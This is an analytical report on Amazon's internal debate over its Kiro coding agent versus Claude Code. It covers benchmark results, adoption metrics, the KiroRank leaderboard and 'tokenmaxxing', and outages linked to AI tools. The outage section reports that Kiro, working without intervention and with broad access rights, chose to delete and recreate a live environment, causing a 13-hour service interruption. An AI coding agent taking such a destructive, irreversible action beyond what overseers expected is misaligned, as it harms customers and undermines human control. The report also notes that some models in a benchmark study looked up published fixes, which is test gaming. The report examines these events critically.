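AIMultiple, a technology research firm, tested both tools twice in 2026 on ten web development tasks. Kalelioğlu's *A-CODE-CLI Bench* covers the June round, in which 11 command-line agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default settings. For each task, the agent built an application from written instructions without human help. Automated checks tested the backend (accounts, data and rules on the server) and the frontend (what the user sees). Claude Code averaged 74.9% on the backend checks and Kiro 64.2%. OpenCode, an open-source agent, scored higher than both, at 77.3%.

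One of the tasks was a helpdesk system in which customers open tickets and support staff handle them. Claude Code and six other agents scored 60% on its backend in all three runs. All seven built one general address for updating a ticket, when the task called for separate addresses for assigning it and changing its status. Kiro scored 60% in its first run, 13.3% in its second, and 0% in its third, in which its server never started, for an average of 24.4%.

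If the ten tasks count equally, Kiro's two bad runs on this one account for (60 − 24.4) / 10, or about 3.6 points of the 10.7-point gap, which is a third of Claude Code's lead. The bad runs may still reflect a real fault, since the other ten agents got the same result every time, and engineers have good reason to dislike a tool that fails unpredictably. But the fault could lie in the service behind the tool, because Kiro reached the model through Amazon's servers and Claude Code through an Anthropic subscription.

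Kiro's main selling point also didn't count in the test, because nobody was there to review a specification before the agent wrote code. Costs were similar, at $1.83 per task for Claude Code and between $1.72 and $2.23 for Kiro. In a memory test, Kalelioğlu had agents read about 112,000 tokens of documents containing 13 invented facts, let them summarize the session, and then deleted the files. Kiro recalled all 13 facts and OpenCode recalled none. Claude Code apparently recalled all 13 too, since it is not on the list of agents that failed or could not take part.

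AIMultiple's February round ranked the tools in the opposite order. Dogan's *AI Coding Benchmark* gave Kiro's code editor 0.71, its command-line version 0.58 and Claude Code 0.55 on a combined scale from 0 to 1. But the editor ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code on the older Opus 4.5. Dogan lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the model for Kiro's command-line version, which is probably a mistake, because Kiro's documentation listed only Claude models two months earlier. The February scores therefore reveal little about the harnesses, though they don't support the engineers' case either.

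Amazon is well placed to run a better test. On July 24, AWS (2026) announced aws-bench, an open-source set of tasks such as diagnosing a failing cloud service. It works with both Claude Code and Kiro's command-line version, but AWS published no results at launch, according to InfoQ's *AWS Releases Aws-Bench to Evaluate Agents on Cloud Tasks* (2026).

A single aws-bench task may not be enough to distinguish the tools. In Classmethod's *Trying aws-bench's Step Functions Diagnostic Task with 17 Models in Kiro CLI* (2026), all 17 models passed all three attempts at one task. Only 10 of the 51 answers mentioned that the faulty program would fail on any input, but this did not affect the pass-or-fail grades.

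### How much the harness matters

Terminal-Bench tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its leaderboard compares Claude Code with Terminus 2, a plain harness from Terminal-Bench's team, but does not include Kiro. The scores below come from Terminal-Bench, except those for Opus 4.6, which come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

| Model | Test version | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Claude Code's lead |
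|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 58.0% | 62.9% | −4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.1 | 70.1% | 63.8% | +6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.1 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | +2.7 |

With Opus 4.8, Claude Code leads by 4.3 ± 3.5 points if the two errors are independent (√(2.5² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.5). With Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, its lead is smaller than the margin of error. But because Claude Code is ahead with all three models, it probably has a small real advantage over a plain harness.

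The Opus 4.6 scores show that small differences can be unreliable. Between versions 2.0 and 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory, and others had instructions that did not match the tests. One task's instructions specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests checked for one in Spark SQL. On the repaired test, Claude Code's score rose by 12.1 points and Terminus 2's by 0.9, which moved Claude Code from behind Terminus 2 to ahead of it.

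Some published gaps are much bigger. *Position* (2026) cites differences of 20 points or more between harnesses running Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, doubt that such gaps come from the harness alone, because most rest on a single run and some harnesses are better connected to the test than others. In one study they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

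Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and other issues from open-source projects. They also repeated identical runs to see how much scores vary by chance. They blocked internet access because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts.

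No harness led consistently across the models. Switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.

The results for Claude Opus 5.5 are the most relevant to Amazon, since Kiro ran mainly on Claude. On 391 of the easier tasks, Claude Code solved 95.1%, OpenCode 93.4% and mini-SWE-agent 93.1%. Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent was 2.0 points, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 3.9. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a bigger lead, but Claude Code had no lead on the 45 hardest tasks. It solved 36 or 37 of them in each of three runs, compared with 37 for mini-SWE-agent and 38 for OpenCode.

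Liu and Han also calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Kalelioğlu found a smaller gap than that between Claude Code and Kiro, using ten tasks. The calculation does not apply exactly because Kalelioğlu gave partial credit, but ten tasks are too few to rule out chance.

The harness can still affect results. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. Kiro could have a similar fault that nobody has measured.

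The harness also matters more when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context and gave it 169 SWE-bench tasks. The model solved 43 tasks with the full conversation, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results and intervened if the agent got stuck. Current models have much larger windows, but work on Amazon's large, old systems could fill even those.

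Another reason not to apply the newest results directly to the dispute is that Claude Code's advantage may have been larger in late 2025 than it is in tests of newer models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's models did better in Codex than in Terminus 2, by 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the later GPT-5.4. The evidence that Claude followed the same pattern is weaker, since Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus 2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported for it.

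### What developers outside Amazon use

Claude Code was popular and growing quickly when the Amazon thread became public. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) surveyed over 10,000 professional developers in January 2026 and found that 18% used Claude Code at work and 91% of its users were satisfied with it. JetBrains recruited most respondents through social media ads that did not mention AI, took about 16% from its own research panel, and weighted the answers by region, experience and familiarity with its products.

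JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which drew on a survey of more than 15,000 developers, found that the share using Claude Code at work had reached 39% by May to July 2026. For 31%, it was the AI coding tool they used most. JetBrains sells competing tools, so it had no obvious reason to overstate Claude Code's use.

Kiro's share was probably small, since neither write-up discusses it and they cover tools with shares as low as 3%. No large 2026 survey seems to report figures for both tools, so it is unclear which one developers who had tried both would choose.

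Counts of public code miss private code and any work the tool doesn't mark as its own. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* ranks Kiro 20th, with an estimated 2,369 contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and lists 514,000 proposed code changes by Claude Code in a single week. These two figures measure different things. AWS reported over 250,000 Kiro developers in November 2025, so the index must miss most of their work.

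### Would the results hold on Amazon's code?

Popularity elsewhere is weak evidence about what works best inside Amazon. Satisfaction scores come from people who use the tool, and those who disliked it may have stopped using it. Employers also influence which tools developers use. In January 2026, 29% of developers used GitHub Copilot at work, compared with 40% at companies with more than 5,000 employees.

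The code in AIMultiple's helpdesk task also differs from Amazon's. The task used FastAPI and a choice of common web frameworks, which appear often in the public code used to train models. Models will have had much less training on Amazon's private libraries. Amazon could make up for this by connecting Kiro to its internal documentation and systems, while an unsupported tool might lack those connections. Kiro could then be the better tool inside Amazon even if Claude Code was better everywhere else.

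In a test closer to Amazon's situation, Microsoft compared Claude Code with its own GitHub Copilot on bugs in Business Central, its business software written in a specialized language called AL. With Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code fixed 67.9% of the bugs (95% interval 65.5 to 69.9) and Copilot fixed 65.9% (64.4 to 67.5), according to Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard. With Opus 4.6, Copilot was ahead, 66.9% to 65.7%. The intervals overlap both times, so Copilot roughly matched Claude Code on Microsoft's own language. Kiro might not have done as well as Copilot, but the result makes it harder to assume that Claude Code would win easily at Amazon.

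The Amazon engineers who had used both tools on the company's code knew how well each worked there, which no outside test measures. They may also have cared about more than how many tasks an agent completes. A Slashdot commenter thought Claude Code's strength lay less in the tool itself than in its plugins and how far users could adapt it to the way they work. A benchmark that runs every agent with default settings would not measure those advantages.

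### Amazon's productivity figures

Amazon's most specific productivity figure for Kiro comes from Mantle, the new engine that runs models for Bedrock. In an account on Amazon's website, CEO Andy Jassy said that six engineers using Kiro built Mantle in 76 days, and that such work might normally take 40 people about a year. That is 456 person-days instead of 14,600, which would make the team about 32 times as productive as usual.

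The 40-person figure is an estimate. Alison Kay, who runs AWS in the UK and Ireland, presented it as the answer she would have given if asked two years earlier, according to ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building*. No second team built the engine without Kiro. Jassy also described the six as very skilled and excited about starting over, and a team of six spends far less time coordinating than a team of 40. Kiro may well have helped a lot, but the figure doesn't separate its effect from those of the team's skill, enthusiasm and small size. It also doesn't compare Kiro with Claude Code.

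Kathy Kam, Kiro's head of engineering, suggested better measures in an interview for *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), where she said an engineer on her team might run as many as 50 agents at once. The article recommends tracking how often a team has to withdraw a release or repeat an instruction to the agent, rather than counting lines of code or proposed changes, which it warns people game. Amazon could have compared those rates between teams using Kiro and teams approved to use Claude Code, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

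## Amazon's figures on how many engineers used Kiro

Amazon has published more about how many of its engineers used Kiro than about how Kiro compared with Claude Code. About 70% of its software engineers used Kiro at least once in January 2026, and 83% of engineers had "adopted" it by May. These figures and the reported target of 80% measure different things, so they don't establish steady progress past a goal. None of them shows how many engineers preferred Kiro.

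### What each percentage counts

| Figure | Who | What they do | When | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Software engineers | Used Kiro at least once | January 2026 | Result |
| 80% | Developers | Use AI for coding at least once a week | Reported February 2026 | Target |
| 83% | Engineers | "Adopted" Kiro | By May 2026 | Result |

The 70% figure comes from Amazon, and Slashdot repeated it when summarizing the Business Insider article about the forum thread. Amazon does not seem to have explained what "adopted" means in the 83% figure. It could mean that an engineer opened Kiro once or used it every week.

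The Financial Times made the 80% target public in February 2026. Amazon employees told the newspaper that 80% of developers were supposed to use AI "for coding tasks" every week, and that the company was monitoring this closely. They did not say that the AI had to be Kiro.

Other outlets tied the target to Kiro. Telecomlive followed its mention of the target with "It wants them on Kiro", and AI CERTs, a certification company, described the target as part of a "Kiro Mandate". But engineers could presumably also have met it by using Amazon Q Developer every week, or an outside tool their team already had. The mistake is understandable, because the limits on outside tools made Kiro the easiest way for many engineers to meet the target.

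Separately from the company-wide 80% target, Amazon's retail division wanted 80% of its engineering teams to adopt "AI-native practices". About 60% had done so by February, according to an internal document described in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026). This figure counts teams by how they work, so it does not mean that Kiro use had fallen since January.

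### An imagined group of 1,000 engineers

Suppose 300 of 1,000 engineers use Kiro every week in January. Another 400 open it once, perhaps because a manager suggested it, and do the rest of their AI coding in a different tool. The remaining 300 have never opened Kiro, though 150 of them use another AI tool every week.

By May, 50 of the regular Kiro users have switched to another tool, and 130 of the engineers who had never opened Kiro have tried it once.

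| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Have opened Kiro at least once | 700 | 830 |
| Use some AI tool for coding every week | 850 | 850 |
| Use Kiro every week | 300 | 250 |

This group matches both of Amazon's results if "adopted" means "has ever opened". It also exceeds the 80% target in both months. But only a quarter of the engineers use Kiro regularly by May, fewer than in January. Someone who opened Kiro once, disliked it and went back to Claude Code counts toward both the 70% and the 83%.

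Regular use of Kiro could equally have grown by more than 13 points. If "adopted" means weekly use, the 83% figure uses a far stricter measure than the January figure. Without a definition of "adopted", the two figures are compatible with either trend.

Amazon also brought the Q Developer command-line tool under the Kiro name, so an engineer who kept using that tool could have become a Kiro user without choosing to switch. Amazon has not published separate figures for the code editor and the command-line version.

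### How Amazon tracked usage

Amazon used an internal system called Clarity to track how often employees used AI tools, according to *Amazon Tracking Employee Usage of AI*, a February 2026 article in The Information that cites two people with knowledge of the tracking. Clarity showed AI use by team, and at least some managers could see which tools people used, including Kiro. Amazon told The Information that it encouraged staff to use its in-house tools and certain approved tools from other companies.

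The same article supports what a supply chain engineer told the Guardian about promotions. In a July memo, Matt Taddy, the vice president in charge of supply chain optimization technology, extended questions about AI use to everyone in his unit who was up for promotion. Previously, only candidates above L7, a middle-management level, had to answer them. The new form asked for specific examples and measurable outcomes, so someone who avoided AI would have had nothing to write, and merely opening Kiro would not have been enough for a good answer.

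The retail division collected more detailed data. Shopifreaks lists weekly deployments (releases of a new version of a program into live use) per engineer, monthly active users, and "Value Deriving Events", which measured how often engineers produced something with AI tools or gave feedback through them. Most of the division's teams were expected to triple the speed of their releases, and People Matters reported that Amazon's senior leadership group followed their progress.

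The division also tracked net promoter scores, which come from asking people how likely they are to recommend a product. Scores for Kiro and Claude Code from engineers who had used both would be much better evidence of preference than a count of users, but Amazon does not seem to have published any.

Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026) reports that Amazon said it does not track teams' use of AI tools, only their use of tokens, to understand cost and efficiency. That is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure, which Amazon could not have known without counting users. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) gives a version that is easier to believe, in which Amazon denies only that it tracks employees' usage as a performance metric.

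### KiroRank

A group of Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked staff by their activity on Kiro. The Miami Herald describes the score as a count of tokens. Employees could also earn badges that appeared beside their names in PhoneTool, the company directory.

A token count rewards waste because an engineer who gets a correct fix from Kiro on the first attempt uses few tokens, while one who has an agent reread the same project all night uses many. Some employees automated prompts unrelated to their jobs. One of them told 404 Media that management had complained they were not using AI enough. According to Tech Newsday, this employee called maximizing the output "the most fun I've had at work". 404 Media withheld the exact methods to protect its sources.

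Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29, 2026. It said internally that the leaderboard had done its job because so many people were now familiar with AI tools. That week, Dave Treadwell, who had co-signed the November memo recommending Kiro, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." He said employees had created the leaderboard with "good intentions" but that it had raised Amazon's costs because people inflated their token use, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, which relays a Financial Times report.

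Amazon said that KiroRank was a beta dashboard and "not a formal or approved tool". *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune only some employees had used it. It is plausible that the tool was unapproved, since engineers at a company like Amazon often build internal tools without asking. But the lack of approval probably mattered little to people who saw the badges in the company directory, or to the employee whose manager wanted more AI use. Some staff enjoyed the competition, and many comments under the closing announcement asked for the leaderboard back.

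KiroRank probably did little to inflate the published percentages directly, because an engineer who uses a thousand times as many tokens as a colleague still counts as one user. The leaderboard could have raised the 83% figure only by attracting people who would not otherwise have opened Kiro, such as those who wanted a badge. A bigger problem with that figure is that a single prompt may have been enough to count someone as a user.

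### MeshClaw

Some employees inflated their token counts with MeshClaw agents, which could sort email, start code deployments and work in apps such as Slack, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. An agent doing these tasks can use many tokens without writing any code, so a rise in AI use at Amazon does not necessarily mean that engineers were coding more with Kiro.

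The Financial Times reported the practice on May 12, more than two weeks before KiroRank closed. Amazon had told staff that it would not use token statistics in performance reviews, but several employees doubted that managers ignored the figures. "Managers are looking at it," said one, in a comment repeated in PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use*. Amazon replied that a small team had developed MeshClaw to automate repetitive work.

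These accounts come from a few anonymous employees, some of whom were describing their coworkers, so they cannot show how common tokenmaxxing was. Treadwell's complaint about costs suggests it went beyond a few pranks. It was also not limited to Kiro. At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", for about 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

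### Normalized deployments

After closing KiroRank, Amazon used a measure called "normalized deployments" instead of token counts. It measures how regularly developers use AI to write meaningful code, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which cites the Financial Times.

Amazon's own publications describe a different, older measure. Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* counts the deployments a team makes per developer per week, after an adjustment, whether or not the team used AI. Amazon may have created a new version that counts only work done with AI, or the press description may have combined two measures.

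The older measure is useful because Amazon can use it to estimate what a tool contributes. Its researchers did this for Q Developer over nine months, with the following model:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + λₜ + βyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the output of team i in week t. The term aᵢ captures lasting differences between teams, and λₜ captures anything that affects every team that week, such as a holiday. The β term carries over part of the previous week's output. Xᵢₜ includes the share of the team using Q Developer and the team's rate of withdrawn releases, and γ measures how output changes with each. The last term, εᵢₜ, is what remains unexplained. The researchers reported early evidence that Q Developer sped up releases.

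Amazon could have compared the effects of Kiro and Claude Code by including the share of engineers using each tool in the same statistical model. The result would still have been open to doubt, because a team that takes up a new tool often changes other habits at the same time. But unlike a count of Kiro users, the comparison would have addressed the engineers' claim that Claude Code made them more productive.

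Deployment counts are harder to inflate than token counts, but a team can still raise its count by splitting one release into two. Amazon Science also found that teams whose on-call engineers received more alarms looked more efficient, because an emergency fix counts as a deployment. In a talk at *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Knight and Otto described a safeguard of checking deployment counts against signs of poor quality, such as reports of severe problems.

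Amazon's retail pilot shows that a high rate of Kiro use is weak evidence of its benefits. Liguori (2026), in *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native*, described about 50 ordinary teams that Amazon followed for most of a year. She said 90% used Kiro alongside other internal tools, yet half the teams increased their deployments less than threefold, while the other half had a median gain of 4.5 times. If the 90% refers to teams, at least 20 of the roughly 25 slower teams used Kiro. Liguori, who works mostly on Kiro, attributed the difference to the faster teams reorganizing their work, for example by writing down knowledge that agents needed.

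Amazon's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* presents 4.5 as the median gain without making clear that this is the median for the better half of the teams. Liguori's account implies that the median for all 50 teams is below 3.75, since it lies midway between a team that gained less than 3 and one that gained at most 4.5. The gain is still very large, but the pilot did not compare Kiro with Claude Code.

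### The October 2026 guidance

The memo to engineers that Terkowitz published on October 27, 2026 calls token use, adoption of AI tools and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" as measures because they are disconnected from what matters. Using them as targets could do harm. Maximizing token use conflicts with Amazon's principle of frugality. Counting lines of code conflicts with "invent and simplify", another of its principles, since an engineer can raise the count by writing needlessly complicated programs.

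However, Amazon kept these measures. The memo says they correlate well with the results that matter and that engineers may use them with care when thinking about their careers and their organization's performance. The correlation does not prove that using more AI makes a team better, because it would also appear if Amazon's strongest teams had adopted AI first.

Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the memo advises managers to look at teams at the 10th percentile of AI adoption to find out why they are not using AI effectively, and at teams at the 90th to check that heavy use is producing matching gains. This is a sensible way to use a flawed measure, because it only helps managers decide where to ask questions. But the teams at the bottom are still asked why they use so little AI, and Tilo notes that the memo does not say whether the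 figures count in formal reviews or promotions.

The memo gives engineers a better option than running pointless tasks. If current AI tools do not help their work, they should document the reasons and take them to their manager. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the memo as calling such a result "a finding, not a failing". Under that rule, the employee whose manager complained about low AI use could have explained the problem instead of automating prompts. How well this works depends on whether managers accept such explanations.

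### What usage can say about preference

The 70% figure is good evidence that Kiro was widely available inside Amazon and that most engineers had at least tried it. It does not conflict with the 1,500 endorsements of Claude Code, since the same person could have used Kiro in January and endorsed Claude Code in February. Many probably did, because people who complained that Kiro was worse had most likely tried it.

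How many engineers preferred Kiro depends on how many of the others used it anyway. Suppose every engineer preferred either Kiro or Claude Code, and 95% of those who preferred Kiro used it in January. If s is the share who preferred Kiro, and 60% of the others also used it because of the rules or their managers, then:

0.95s + 0.60(1 − s) = 0.70, so s ≈ 0.29

If only 30% of the others used it, s rises to about 0.62. The 70% figure is therefore consistent with either fewer than a third of engineers preferring Kiro or a clear majority preferring it. Amazon has not published anything that would help choose between these assumptions.

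The share of engineers who did not use Kiro is somewhat more informative than the share who did, because Amazon was pressing them to use it. About 30% of software engineers did not open Kiro in January, two months after two senior vice presidents had recommended it. Some were probably on leave, wrote little code or still used Q Developer, so they cannot all be counted as having rejected Kiro. But if engineers had been eager to use it, more of them would probably have opened it by then.

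The most useful figure would be how often engineers who could freely use both Kiro and Claude Code chose each one for similar work. Some managers could already see in Clarity which tools their staff used. Amazon may therefore have been able to calculate this figure for teams approved to use Claude Code, and for many more engineers after it opened access in May.

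## Outages and costs linked to AI coding tools at Amazon

In December 2025, an AWS cost-reporting service went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China after Kiro reportedly deleted the environment it ran in. Journalists have since linked AI tools to outages on Amazon's retail site in March 2026, and a failed project that used Claude cost $1.8 million. Amazon disputes much of this coverage. Even where the reports are right, they give little reason to prefer Kiro over outside tools, or the reverse, because most of the failures involved permissions, review or cost control, which matter for any agent.

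### The December 2025 interruption

The Financial Times described the incident in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. Combined with Amazon's statements, their account gives roughly this sequence:

1. AWS engineers gave Kiro a problem to fix in a live system and did not intervene while it worked.
2. Kiro had the access rights of an engineer, which were broader than expected.
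3. It settled on a plan to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings the service ran on.
4. The engineers had not required a second person's approval, as they normally would.
5. AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was down for 13 hours.

Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a common fix for a test system that nobody is using. Doing the same in production can leave customers without the service until the rebuild is finished.

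Amazon published a rebuttal on February 20, blaming "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, counters that Cost Explorer failed throughout AWS's separate mainland China system. Both accounts could be right if a single region serves that whole system. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving its length, and did not deny that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment, so the dispute is mostly about the cause.

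Two controls could have stopped the deletion. One is Kiro's permission prompt. Amazon told The Stack (*AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*) that Kiro asks before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise. The other is the AWS role, a set of access rights that limits what a user, or a tool acting for that user, can do. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion even if Kiro had attempted it.

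Amazon explained the access role but did not say whether Kiro requested approval before the deletion. Either an engineer made the bad decision by approving the deletion, or someone left that decision to Kiro by setting it to act without approval. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which fits the second case better.

Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The same access rights would have allowed it, but an engineer will usually look for a smaller fix before deleting a live environment. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, made a similar point in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026), saying that people act with an understanding of the wider system, while an AI uses whatever it has access to in pursuit of its goal. If Kiro did choose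 the deletion, Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" is misleading, because Kiro made a poor choice that the broad role allowed.

Amazon has since introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The peer review requirement suggests that Amazon thought the missing approval mattered. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

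### The disputed second incident

The Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools. Three employees said the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, the tool Kiro replaced. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that a second incident had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon, so the remaining dispute is about which part of the company it affected. The Financial Times does not seem to have accepted Amazon's correction, since it repeated in March that AWS had suffered at least two incidents.

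The location hardly matters for the choice of tools. Q Developer was Amazon's own product, so the incident is not evidence that outside tools were riskier.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours on March 5, 2026, and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the March 5 outage and 120,000 in a March 2 incident in which customers saw wrong delivery times.

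Dave Treadwell asked engineers to attend the retail division's normally optional weekly operations meeting on March 10. A briefing note for the meeting, quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each failure affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards.

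Someone reportedly deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg says the Financial Times saw both versions of the document, while Tech Brew credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or the organizers may have decided that the reference overstated AI's role.

Amazon said in a second rebuttal, published on March 11, that only one of the outages discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a broader impact than they should have.

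The rebuttal and the briefing note conflict less than they seem to. Amazon was describing a few outages from a single week, while the trend in the note went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg. So AI-assisted changes could have contributed to several earlier outages but only one in March. "AI-written code" is also a narrow category that would not obviously include an agent deleting an environment, as Kiro reportedly did in December.

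Amazon also said the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the engineer was acting on an AI tool's bad advice. A person reading the wiki directly could have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed that the page was old. The incident also weakens the argument for Kiro that it has easier access to internal documentation, since this helps only if the documentation is current. Amazon did not name the tool. Tech Brew cites a Business Insider report that linked one store outage to Amazon Q, and this may be the same incident.

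Some engineers attributed Amazon's problems to job cuts. They told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon denies that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

### Senior approval and the Financial Times' corrections

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's briefing note also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. In its rebuttal, Amazon said it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI, which did not rule out an existing requirement. Amazon went further in a statement to Rogelberg for *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), saying that these engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

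Part of the confusion may come from a 90-day "code safety reset" that Amazon reportedly imposed on about 335 important retail systems, including ordering and payments. Engineers needed extra approvals to change these systems and had to document their changes more fully. If the reset applied to all changes, an engineer using AI on the payment system would have faced more review, even though Amazon had made no rule about AI. This doesn't explain why the note reportedly singled out AI-assisted changes. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon later narrowed or dropped.

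Amazon said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but not which ones, and the newspaper does not seem to have published a list. It may have corrected the claim that the approval rule was new. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, an early summary, said that engineers "now" needed approval, but the equivalent sentence in a copy of the Financial Times article that circulated on a mailing list does not include "now". The newspaper may have removed the word, or The Decoder may have added it. If the circulated copy is the corrected version, the Financial Times kept its main claims, including the existence of the approval rule.

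### The $1.8 million Claude bill

Amazon used Claude Sonnet to match author details with listings on its shopping site, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*. The project failed, ran 860% over budget, and went unnoticed for five months. If the $1.8 million in TechRadar's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude* is the total cost, the budget was about $190,000 (1.8 million ÷ 9.6). TechRadar's August 2026 article said the money went on "menial coding tasks", but the task in the original Financial Times report of July 30 was not coding.

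An extract in OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* describes attempts to move tasks "from conventional programming to using AI models". In this project, the model presumably did the matching itself, whereas a conventional program would have applied fixed rules at almost no cost per record. None of the reports names Claude Code, Kiro or any other coding tool.

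An Amazon spokesperson told PYMNTS that the newspaper had cherry-picked "small, isolated examples". That neither confirms nor disputes the figures, so "admits" is also too strong. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* places the same statement in an internal presentation, but a complaint about cherry-picking makes more sense as a reply to reporters. The article also lists two smaller overruns, of $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a system for speeding up deliveries.

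The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* explains how such a bill can grow unnoticed. A faulty program often crashes, but a badly configured AI job may keep resending the same prompt or process the whole catalog instead of a sample, and Amazon would find out only from the monthly bill. This is a general explanation, not the reported cause. Monthly billing would also explain a delay of weeks, but not one of five months. A senior employee told the Financial Times that it was hard to work out what anything involving AI cost, so Amazon may have had trouble tracing charges to particular projects.

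The Next Web adds that Bedrock offers half-price processing for large batches, and that Anthropic's smaller Haiku model costs a third as much as Sonnet. Using both would have cut the bill to about $300,000, still over budget. A spending limit or an early warning would have helped more. Amazon's engineers were building automated guardrails for future projects.

The overspending was also unrelated to Amazon's decision to open Claude Code to all corporate staff in May. It had gone undetected for five months when engineers described it at a meeting on July 28, so it must have begun by the end of February.

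### Would a different tool have helped?

Claude Code could have deleted the same environment in December if an engineer had run it with the same role and without a second approval. Amazon's approval rule for outside tools, if already in force, would have limited Claude Code's use on the system but would not have restricted Kiro's access.

Amazon could reasonably argue that one recommended tool is easier to secure, because the company has to set up permissions and train staff only once. But Kiro was a poor example in 2025, when its separate versions had incompatible permission rules. The role and the second approval are also outside the harness, so Amazon can apply both to any tool.

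Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that errors and security flaws could become more widespread if all the big cloud companies used the same AI coding platform. The same could happen inside Amazon if most of its engineers used Kiro. Adding Claude Code would reduce the risk from faults in Kiro's own software, but not from faults in the Claude models that both tools use.

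The incidents don't establish which tool is safer, because Amazon has not published how many changes engineers made with each tool or how many of those changes caused outages. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Mueller said the standard for AI code should be the human error rate.

Kiro is linked to one reported outage and Claude Code to none, but engineers had much less freedom to use Claude Code in production. Suppose engineers made 100,000 production changes with Kiro, one of which caused an outage, and 5,000 with Claude Code. Even if the tools were equally risky, there would be about a 95% chance of seeing no outages from Claude Code.

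## The May 2026 reversal and what explains it

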